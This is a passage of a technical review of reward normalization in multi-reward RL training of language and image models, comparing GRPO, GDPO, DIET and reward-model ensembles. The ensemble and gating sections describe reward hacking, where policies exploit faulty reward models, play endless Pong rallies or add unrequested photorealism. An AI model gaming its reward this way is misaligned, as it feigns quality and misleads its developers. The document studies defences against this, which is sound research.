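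Ye and colleagues illustrate the proof with a group of three in which two captions have fixed scores of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If the third scores (0.50, 0.50), the totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00, and GRPO gives advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. A difference of 0.05 in total reward becomes a difference of 1.7 in advantage. Under GDPO, the z-scores for the two rewards nearly cancel, leaving 0.03, 0.03 and −0.05, so a prompt on which the responses only trade one reward for the other has little influence on training. This is a better argument for GDPO than the proof, since a difference of 0.05 may well be noise. GRPO without division by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages small, at 0.03, −0.02 and −0.02.

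### Tool calling

A language model calls a tool by writing a structured request, such as the name of a weather service and a city. The NVIDIA researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 such tasks for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. The format reward is 1 if the output has all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and depends on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match the known answer. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged each result over five training runs.

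| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, all five runs ended with no correctly formatted outputs. The different ranges of the two rewards probably explain much of this. If only one response in a group of four has the right format and all four are equally correct, its advantage without the division is 0.75. If only one has a perfect tool call and the other three have the lowest correctness score, its advantage is 4.5. Prompts on which correctness varies therefore far outweigh those on which only format does. With the division, both advantages are 1.5.

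GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not help the model learn the format when both rewards vary within a group. Suppose one response has the perfect tool call but the wrong format, another has the right format but the lowest correctness score, and the other two fail at both. GRPO gives the well-formatted response an advantage of −0.26, so training makes it less likely. GDPO gives the first two responses the same positive advantage. This greatly boosts correct formatting at the start of training, when the smaller model rarely gets the format right.

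GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest, and the averages do not show how they arose. One run that never learns the format can lower a five-run average by up to 20 points, so the 4-point gap for the smaller model could mean either that GDPO helped every run or that fewer of its runs went badly. During training, the median GDPO run reached higher scores than the median GRPO run on both rewards, but GDPO runs varied more in how long they took to learn the format.

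### Mathematics with a limit on length

For mathematics, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. In testing, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens, and the researchers averaged the results over 16 responses per question. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition.

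| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

GDPO did not make any of the models more accurate on AIME. It made their answers much shorter at a lower cost in accuracy than GRPO did. The smallest model lost 0.4 points with GDPO and 6.7 with GRPO, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between the methods is equivalent to about two problems. (The paper's text gives this difference as 6.7 points, where its table has 6.3.)

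The evidence that GDPO improves on GRPO is stronger for length than for accuracy. In 15 comparisons, covering three models on five test sets, GDPO had fewer overlong answers every time. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one.

The pass-rate formula from the first section predicts the result for length. Both methods taught the smallest model to satisfy the limit almost always within about 100 steps, which makes an overlong response rare and, under GDPO, expensive. Consider a group of 16 responses with eight correct answers, one of them too long:

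| Response | Number in the group | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

According to a summary of *GDPO* for the ICML conference, a problem with GRPO is that it can give the same score to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. GDPO separates them, but in this group it ranks the wrong answer well above the correct one, because the penalty for exceeding the length limit is about twice the penalty for being wrong. Most developers who object to the tie would presumably want the correct answer ranked higher.

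This exchange rate does not explain why GDPO was usually also more accurate. On the smallest model, correctness fell early under both methods while the policy learned to write less. It recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew again. GRPO's stretching of near-ties may have contributed to this difference, as may the batch step, which the researchers applied only to GDPO.

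### Lower weights and conditional rewards

A developer who cares more about correct answers than short ones would naturally lower the weight on length. The researchers tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditional length reward, which is 1 only if the response is both short enough and correct. Each cell shows AIME accuracy, then the share of overlong answers.

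| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional reward | GDPO, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the original reward, halving the length weight changed the share of overlong answers by less than one percentage point under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit. The researchers conclude that weights are unreliable when one objective is much easier than another, because the model maximizes the easy one whatever its weight.

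Standardization also reduces the effect of the weights, in a different way for each method. Under GDPO, the penalty for a failure grows as the failure becomes rarer, which offsets a lower weight. In the group of 16, the penalty for an overlong answer is 2.1 times the penalty for a wrong one at a length weight of 1, and still slightly larger at 0.5. A correct but overlong answer clearly outranks a wrong short one only at 0.25, which is also where the results began to change.

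Under GRPO, any positive length weight creates the same incentive to write shorter answers when all 16 answers to a problem are correct or all are wrong. The total rewards then differ only because of length. Lowering the weight to 0.25 shrinks those differences and their standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. GDPO avoids this problem by applying the weight after standardizing.

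Under the conditional reward, a wrong answer no longer earns anything for being short, so a correct answer outranks a wrong one at any positive weights, whether or not the developer standardizes the rewards. In the group of 16, GDPO's advantage for the correct but overlong answer rises from −2.78 to 0.11, and its advantage for the wrong short answers falls from −0.72 to −1.82. When every answer to a problem is wrong, length has no influence.

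With this reward and equal weights, the GDPO model reached 57.7% on AIME, 2.3 points above the untrained model, and 12.3% of its answers were too long, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model. GRPO reached 53.3%, with more than twice as many overlong answers as GDPO. Lower weights now visibly increased the share of overlong answers. The share rose with each reduction in weight under GRPO, while nearly all of the increase under GDPO came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

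The sweep is also the best evidence that GDPO does more than change the relative weight of the rewards. If that were its only effect, some weight should have let GRPO match it. Averaged over the five test sets, GRPO's most accurate setting reached 70.6% accuracy with 20.2% of answers too long, while GDPO reached 71.2% with 13.8%. For each of GRPO's eight settings, at least one GDPO setting was more accurate and had fewer overlong answers. But many of the accuracy differences are only about a point, and the paper reports no repeat runs for mathematics.

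The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. They first rewarded the share of tests passed and length, with the length reward again conditional on correctness. GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO on four test sets. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. GDPO with three rewards passed 0.2 to 3.3 points fewer tests than GDPO with two across the four sets, as one would expect if the new reward diluted the others.

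### Comparisons from other groups

*Two is better than one*, also discussed in the translation section, trains models without an answer key. One reward measures how many sampled responses agree on an answer, and the other measures the model's confidence in its own words. When the researchers added the rewards before standardizing them, the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. Standardizing them separately corrected the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. Training remained stable only after they added a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for the policy's overconfidence. Balancing the rewards does not prevent both from being high when the model is wrong.

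Ye and colleagues report a much larger effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on three rewards: precision (the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something visible), coverage of a reference caption, and writing quality. The table compares standardizing each reward separately with adding the rewards first, at equal weights. DCScore measures accuracy and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well the caption supports answers to questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

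| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Rewards standardized separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Adding the rewards before standardizing them made the model worse than no training. All three rewards have the same range, so mismatched units cannot be the cause, although their spreads may have differed. The captions also became shorter, which suggests that the policy may have learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. A run with separate standardization but no length rule produced even shorter captions, with an average length of 81, and a DCScore of 39.0. Separate standardization was therefore not enough to prevent this kind of failure in the system.

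They also still had to choose the weights. For their main results, they gave precision a third of the weight of each of the other two rewards because this worked better in practice. Compared with equal weights, this weighting raised the CapArena score from −12.0 to −3.8 and lowered DCScore from 52.0 to 50.8.

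## Correct answers combined with side rewards

Developers often have one main goal, such as correct answers, and a few side rewards for length, format or style. Standardizing the rewards can upset the balance between them, whether it is done before or after adding them together. If the developer adds the rewards first, the weight on a side reward stops mattering when every response in a group is correct. If the developer standardizes first, each additional side reward reduces the influence of correctness.

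### A length weight that cancels out

As with NVIDIA's length limit, the weight on a length penalty has no effect under GRPO when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Overthinker's DIET*. Response i gets the reward rᵢ − αpᵢ, where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, pᵢ is a penalty that grows with length, and α is the penalty's weight. Suppose every response in the group is correct.

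1. Every rᵢ is 1, so the totals are 1 − αpᵢ and their mean is 1 − αp̄.
2. Each total differs from the mean by −α(pᵢ − p̄).
3. The standard deviation of the totals is ασₚ, where σₚ is the standard deviation of the penalties.
4. Dividing gives an advantage of −(pᵢ − p̄)/σₚ, and α has cancelled.

A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1. When every response is wrong, this pushes the model to write less on problems it cannot yet solve. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so α matters again if ασₚ is about as small as that constant.)

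On partly solved prompts, α does not cancel completely. If a share c of the responses is correct, and correctness and length are independent within the group, the advantage is

(rᵢ − c)/s − α(pᵢ − p̄)/s, with s = √(c(1 − c) + α²σₚ²).

An answer whose penalty is one standard deviation higher loses ασₚ/s in advantage. The table gives this loss for groups of eight when σₚ is 0.3.

| Weight α | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct | All correct or all wrong |
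|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 1 |

Lowering the length penalty's weight increases the mismatch between prompts. At a weight of 1, the penalty counts 1.5 times as much on a fully solved prompt as on one with a single failure. At 0.01, it counts 110 times as much. A developer who chooses a tiny weight so that length only breaks ties still gets strong pressure towards short answers, nearly all of it from prompts where correctness has no influence.

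Within a group, the trade-off between correctness and brevity stays fixed, because a correct answer is always worth 1/α units of penalty. The distortion is in how strongly training favors short answers on one prompt compared with another. Leaving out the division by s would also prevent this distortion, because α would then remain in the advantage.

### How DIET restores the weight

Chen and colleagues want a stronger length penalty on easy problems, so their training method, DIET, sets α to 0.5 times the share of correct answers. To stop GRPO from overriding this weight, they standardize correctness and the penalty separately:

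advantage = z(correctness) − α × z(penalty).

With σₚ at 0.3 again, going from seven to eight correct answers raises the penalty's influence from 0.44 to 0.50. Adding the rewards first would have raised it from 0.37 to 1. DIET also varies the penalty's strength in cycles during training, and adding first would have cancelled those cycles on fully solved prompts.

Standardizing each reward before adding them makes the value of a correct answer, relative to the penalty, vary from group to group. If α is 0.5 on every prompt, a correct answer offsets 1.2 units of penalty when four of eight answers are correct and 1.8 units when seven are. If the rewards are added before standardization, it offsets 2 units in both cases.

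The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged its results over five mathematics test sets. DIET takes one of its penalty formulas from Kimi 1.5 RL, an earlier method.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 10,280 |
| Kimi 1.5 RL | 35.0% | 4,050 |
| DIET, adaptive weight only | 49.9% | 5,723 |
| DIET, full method | 50.2% | 6,097 |

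DIET shortened answers by 41% without reducing accuracy, but these figures do not isolate the effect of separate standardization. To test that effect, Chen and colleagues trained models with and without separate standardization at several penalty settings, and found that it kept accuracy higher as answers got shorter. The full method did so badly without it that they left that run out of their plot, so the size of that difference is unknown.

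The weight has a large effect under the remedy. In a preliminary test with one part of DIET, raising the base weight from 0.1 to 1 shortened the average answer from 5,988 to 2,194 tokens and lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 39.2%.

### How five equal rewards dilute correctness

Separate standardization causes a different problem as the number of rewards grows, because correctness has less influence on the advantage. With five uncorrelated rewards at equal weights, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is only 0.45, by the formula from the translation section. Correctness then accounts for a fifth of the advantage's variance, and the side rewards account for the rest.

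At a pass rate of 50%, a correct answer has a z-score of 1 for correctness. The sum of the other four z-scores has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the sum is roughly normal, it falls below −1 for about 31% of correct answers, and training makes those answers less likely. At a 90% pass rate, a correct answer's z-score for correctness is only 0.33, and 43% of correct answers get a negative advantage. Giving correctness a weight of 4 would raise its correlation with the advantage to 0.89 and, at a 50% pass rate, reduce the share of correct answers with a negative advantage from 31% to about 2%.

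The four failed runs that Verma reports may be examples of this. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its five rewards were F1 (word overlap with the reference answer, the measure of correctness), grounding, cost, redundancy and an action penalty.

| Run | What was new | Outcome | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five rewards standardized separately | Failed, no score recorded | Dilution |
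| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or unstable, no score recorded | Conflict between rewards |
| G3 | Gates on the strategy rewards | Ran out of memory near step 213, no learning | Implementation problems, no gain |
| G4 | "Budgeted marginal utility" | No learning by about step 250 | Diluted F1 signal |

Verma attributes two of the failures to dilution in the tables, but to correlations between the rewards in the text, because a good search tends to be both better grounded and more expensive. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since positive correlations would reduce dilution. If every pair of rewards had a correlation of 0.5, correctness would have a correlation of 0.77 with the advantage rather than 0.45. Negative correlations would make dilution worse, and F1 may well be negatively correlated with a reward for low cost. Readers cannot check this because the post-mortem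 gives neither the correlations nor the weights.

These run logs are weak evidence. Each run tested a different variant, one ran out of memory, two have no recorded score, and none changed only the normalization. The successful run that Verma compares them with is also hard to judge, because its accuracy on TriviaQA was 66.7% on about 36 questions but 44.0% when Verma retested it on 500. Several unrelated faults could have produced the four failures, which Verma calls a clean negative result. NVIDIA's coding experiments, in which a third reward lowered the share of tests passed, are better evidence for dilution.

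### Discounting rewards the model has mastered

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes lowering the weight of any reward that is already close to its maximum. It standardizes each reward separately and then multiplies reward k's z-score by

wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ, where sₖ = (batch mean − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

Here wₖ is the developer's weight, sₖ measures how close the model is to mastering the reward, and γ sets the strength of the discount. Training recomputes sₖ for every batch, so this method deliberately has no fixed exchange rate between rewards.

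For a 0-or-1 reward, sₖ is the pass rate, and the discount offsets the increase in the penalty for a failure as failures become rarer. The table shows the gap between a success and a failure after the discount, with wₖ = 1.

| Pass rate | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At γ = 0.5, the gap simplifies to 1/√p, where p is the pass rate, so the penalty for a failure is about the same at 90% as at 99%. This assumes that the group has the same pass rate as the batch, which is often impossible for small groups. The paper's math experiments used groups of four, where a single failure gives a gap of 2.3 before the discount. At a batch pass rate of 99% and γ = 0.5, the discount cuts that gap to 0.23.

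The discount can also change which answers training encourages. In the group of 16 from the tool-calling section, separate standardization ranked a wrong short answer above a correct one that was too long. If the whole batch had that group's pass rates, any γ above about 0.35 would reverse the ranking. Making the correct answer's advantage positive would take a larger γ. Its z-scores are 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, and the shares still to be gained are 0.5 for correctness and 0.0625 for length, so γ would have to exceed ln(3.75/0.97)/ln(0.5/0.0625), or about 0.65. The paper proves a general threshold of this form.

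In the main repeated experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model received the full reward for length if its answer was at most 1,024 tokens long, and none if it was longer than 2,048. The table shows mean accuracy across four mathematics test sets and two or three training runs. SAW, a competing method, weights each standardized reward according to its spread relative to its mean.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
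|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation discount, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The discount beat GDPO by 7.3 points, but its answers were 76% longer. SAW's answers were as long as the discount's, and its score came within 2.5 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Much of the gain over GDPO may therefore come from allowing longer answers. The baselines did not include GDPO with a lower fixed weight on length, the simplest alternative.

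In 15 further comparisons on mathematics, with one training run per configuration, training with the discount gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 and more overlong answers in 10. On coding, the discount raised the share of tests passed on three of four test sets.

A low average reward can come from a faulty checker rather than from room to improve. If a length checker sometimes gives 0 to short answers, the model will seem worse at keeping answers short than it is, and the weight on length will rise. To test the effect of such errors, the researchers randomly set 30% of length rewards to zero. Accuracy fell less with the discount at γ = 0.75 (2.1 points) than with GDPO (5.9 points), but each method was run only once.

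### Small fixed weights on standardized bonuses

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, leave the main reward in its own units and add standardized bonuses with a small weight. They train a model to write short fiction, which has no correct answer. The main reward is a win rate, the share of the seven other stories in the group that a frozen copy of the model judges to be worse. With both optional bonuses, the total is

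win rate + 0.1 × z(novelty) + 0.1 × z(usefulness).

The researchers subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the 0.1 weight on novelty cannot cancel. One standard deviation of novelty is always worth 0.1 of win rate. However, the value of a raw unit of novelty varies, because standardizing magnifies tiny differences when the stories are about equally novel.

A weight of 0.1 is also larger than it looks. Beating one more story raises the win rate by 1/7, or 0.14. If the judge ranks all eight stories consistently, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. If the three parts of the total are also uncorrelated, each bonus has a correlation of about 0.28 with the total.

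The bonuses had mixed effects on three benchmarks. The first two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's. LechMazur scores stories on 18 criteria.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate only | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| With novelty bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| With both bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

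Motwani and colleagues write that the bonuses sometimes give strong gains, but the LechMazur score rose by only 1.4 points, and the win rates fell by 8 to 20 points. Some of this may be noise, since three other runs that changed only the order in which training introduced the judging criteria ranged from 51% to 72% on Creative Writing v3. But on FictionBench those three runs scored between 73.9% and 81.0%, well above both runs with bonuses, so the bonuses probably hurt there.

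### Gates and vetoes

A developer can also switch a side reward on or off by rule. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, do this for image generators with three standardized rewards. The preference reward predicts which images people like, the faithfulness reward measures how much of the requested content appears, and the constraint reward measures how free the image is of unwanted additions. When they trained on preference alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

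They combine the three as

R = z̄(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g × z(constraint).

The gate g is 1 when a classifier labels the prompt as strict and 0 otherwise. For example, a request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for a few flowers, so g is 0 and the constraint reward is off. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and the classifier agreed with their labels on 89.5%, so roughly one prompt in ten may get the wrong gate.

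The bar over z marks a veto. Detectors look for known ways of exploiting the preference reward, such as garbled text that the prompt did not request or photorealism in a cartoon. If a relevant detector finds one, the preference score becomes

z̄ = min(z, 0).

The veto lowers a flagged image's preference score from 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. An additive penalty of 1 would have left the first image with 0.5, so an exploit that raised the preference score enough could still have earned a positive one. The veto prevents this, but a high faithfulness score can still give a flagged image a high total.

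Ban and colleagues set every weight to 1 in all their experiments, but the trade-offs between their rewards still vary. Satisfying a constraint adds nothing on a prompt that isn't strict, and in a flagged image, appeal above the average cannot offset a loss of faithfulness.

On a public leaderboard where users choose between two images without knowing which model made them, the method raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 points. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, and the new score has a 13-point margin of error. These gains come from the whole method, which also averages the weights of several separately trained models, so they don't show how much the gates and vetoes contributed.

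When correctness is the main goal, it can gate the side rewards, as in NVIDIA's conditional length reward. This limits dilution. If side rewards are never negative and wrong answers get 0 on all of them, a wrong answer cannot outrank a correct one, however many side rewards there are. But when every answer in a group is correct, they all qualify for the side rewards, so α still cancels under GRPO.

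## Penalizing disagreement in a reward-model ensemble

In overoptimization, a learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, as happened with Ban and colleagues' image generator. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in that set, some of which the reward model scores far too highly. One defence is to train several reward models for the same purpose, called an ensemble, and lower a response's score when they disagree about it. The strength of this penalty depends on the scale of the scores, and therefore on whether and how the developer standardizes them.

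Disagreement among the members is a plausible sign that a score is wrong, because training on the comparisons makes their scores similar only for responses like those in the training data. For other responses, the scores depend more on random factors such as each network's starting weights, so the members are likely to make different mistakes. Mistakes that all the members share cause no disagreement.

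### Averaging normalized predictors

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari agents on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They usually fitted three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and computed the reward by "independently normalizing each of these predictors and then averaging the results". They normalized the training rewards to a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The paper does not specify which samples they used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

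As with a sum of different rewards, normalizing first keeps the scores with the widest spread from dominating. Without it, one predictor could outweigh two others that agree.

Christiano and colleagues call the scale of the reward arbitrary because they could have adjusted the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions instead. Subtracting the mean could have changed the best policy if episodes had varied in length, but they had already removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, which is that when an episode ends can reveal the task.

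In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", Christiano et al. (2017) used disagreement between reward predictors to choose which clips to show people, rather than penalizing it. They picked the pairs of clips on which the predictors' forecasts of the human choice varied most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. To guard against overoptimization, they kept collecting comparisons during training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

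Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement tracks error in reward models for summaries. They took the labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. They suspect the ensemble members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained network. A penalty based on such a weak signal would miss many errors and lower the scores of many good responses.

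### Five reward models and a gold standard

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people.

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts.
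2. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, picked the better response in each pair.
3. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of these choices, because human annotators disagree about that often.
4. They trained five much smaller reward models on all the comparisons with identical settings. The members differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.
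5. They optimized the language model against the ensemble and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its responses.

They compared three ways to combine the members' scores. Mean optimization uses the average, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is taken across the five scores for one response and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

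Suppose that four members of an ensemble score a response correctly and the fifth scores it d points too high. The mean rises by d/5, so a policy can gain by exploiting the faulty member. The lowest score doesn't change. The variance rises from 0 to 0.16d², so the mean minus λ times the variance changes by 0.2d − 0.08d² at λ = 0.5. This change is negative only if d is above 2.5. A smaller overestimate still raises the score, by at most 0.125 points. The penalty is the same if the fifth member is right and the other four score the response d points too low.

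### What the penalty added to averaging

Coste and colleagues first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under mean optimization, but not under the other two objectives. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than single models' when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

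These percentages are hard to interpret because preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 1 point higher, the same improvement would be a 21% gain. Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the gold model scored an ensemble's response above a single reward model's response to the same prompt.

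| Optimization | Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the three objectives were nearly tied, at 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Under PPO, the penalty scored 7 to 8 points higher than averaging alone, although PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single reward model was used for comparison.

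With PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model, this required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Averaging narrows the spread of the scores, which makes a given KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, but this effect is far too small to explain the twentyfold difference in coefficients. For example, if the members' scores had a correlation of 0.7, the mean would vary only about 13% less than each member's score.

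The sample responses show the kind of failure the penalty prevented. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The variance-penalized policy avoided this repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. The ensemble evidently gave little protection against false statements.

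### Why the coefficient depends on the scale

Multiplying every member's scores by a multiplies their mean by a and their variance by a². The penalized score becomes

a × mean − λa² × variance = a × (mean − aλ × variance).

The factor a outside the brackets does not affect the ranking of responses, but the factor a inside them does. If the scores double, a coefficient of 0.5 acts as a coefficient of 1 would on the original scores.

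In the following example, all five members give response A a score of 1.5, while their individual scores for response B are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Scores | Response | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | B | 3 | 2 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Doubled | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | B | 6 | 2 | 4.59 | 2 |

The variance penalty ranks B first on the original scale and A first on the doubled one, even though only the scale of the members' scores has changed. The other three rules give the same ranking on both scales. A standard deviation is in the same units as the scores, so it doubles when they do. Standardizing the combined score afterwards would not fix the variance penalty, because this divides the mean and the penalty by the same number.

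Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, so a moderate change of scale might have made little difference in their experiment. But their value of 0.5 would act like 5 for a developer whose reward models' scores were ten times as spread out.

Their paper does not describe standardizing the members. Matching the members' scales was probably unnecessary for this ensemble. The difference between two scores predicts the log odds of a preference, so five models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings should end up with similar scales. Members trained on different data, or with different architectures, might not. But the shared data do not align the members' offsets, which also affect the variance.

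### Deriving the coefficient from the KL penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ so that developers need not tune it. They treat a response's reward as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one. The adversary pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two distributions. Under the adversary's best choice, the response is worth

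−β ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the possible rewards r. When β is very large, this approaches the mean, and when β is close to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β).

This formula shows how to adjust the penalty when the scale changes. If the scores double and the developer doubles β, the variance divided by 2β also doubles, so the ranking stays the same. A developer who keeps β fixed has to halve λ by hand.

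For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β to the policy's own KL coefficient, though they note that the two could differ. In the PPO experiments with a KL coefficient of 0.01, their formula would give a λ of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. At λ = 50, the penalty for a single member's overestimate outweighs the gain from it once the error exceeds 0.025 points, so the policy would avoid nearly any response on which the members differ.

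They also point out that a variance penalty can push a score below that of the most pessimistic member, which no distribution over the members' scores can justify. In the table, B's penalized score on the doubled scale equals its lowest score, and at any larger scale it would fall below its lowest score. The exact formula can't give a result below the lowest score. With β = 1, it gives B 2.16 on the original scale and 3.46 on the doubled one, so B stays ahead of A. The ranking still depends on scale, because A would rank first at four times the original scores.

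Small ensembles also measure the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed rewards, Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimate at about 71%, so a response that deserves a 1-point penalty could easily receive 0.3 or 1.7. (They divide by one less than the number of members, while Coste and colleagues divide by the number itself. For five members, this makes the penalty 25% larger at the same λ.)

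### Disagreement after standardization

Standardizing each member's rewards before computing the penalty, for example over the current policy's responses, would remove the dependence on scale but also change what the penalty can detect.

1. Each member's z-scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over these responses.
2. The disagreement on one response is the average of the members' squared z-scores minus the square of their average.
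3. Averaged over all the responses, the first of these terms is 1. The second is the variance of the ensemble's mean, which is 1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k, where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of members.
4. The average disagreement is therefore (k − 1)/k × (1 − ρ).

The formula now depends only on the number of members and their correlation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of it for the members' errors, with an extra factor σ², the variance of those errors. They set each member's scale on a separate calibration sample and keep it fixed, so the members' disagreement still grows when their errors grow.

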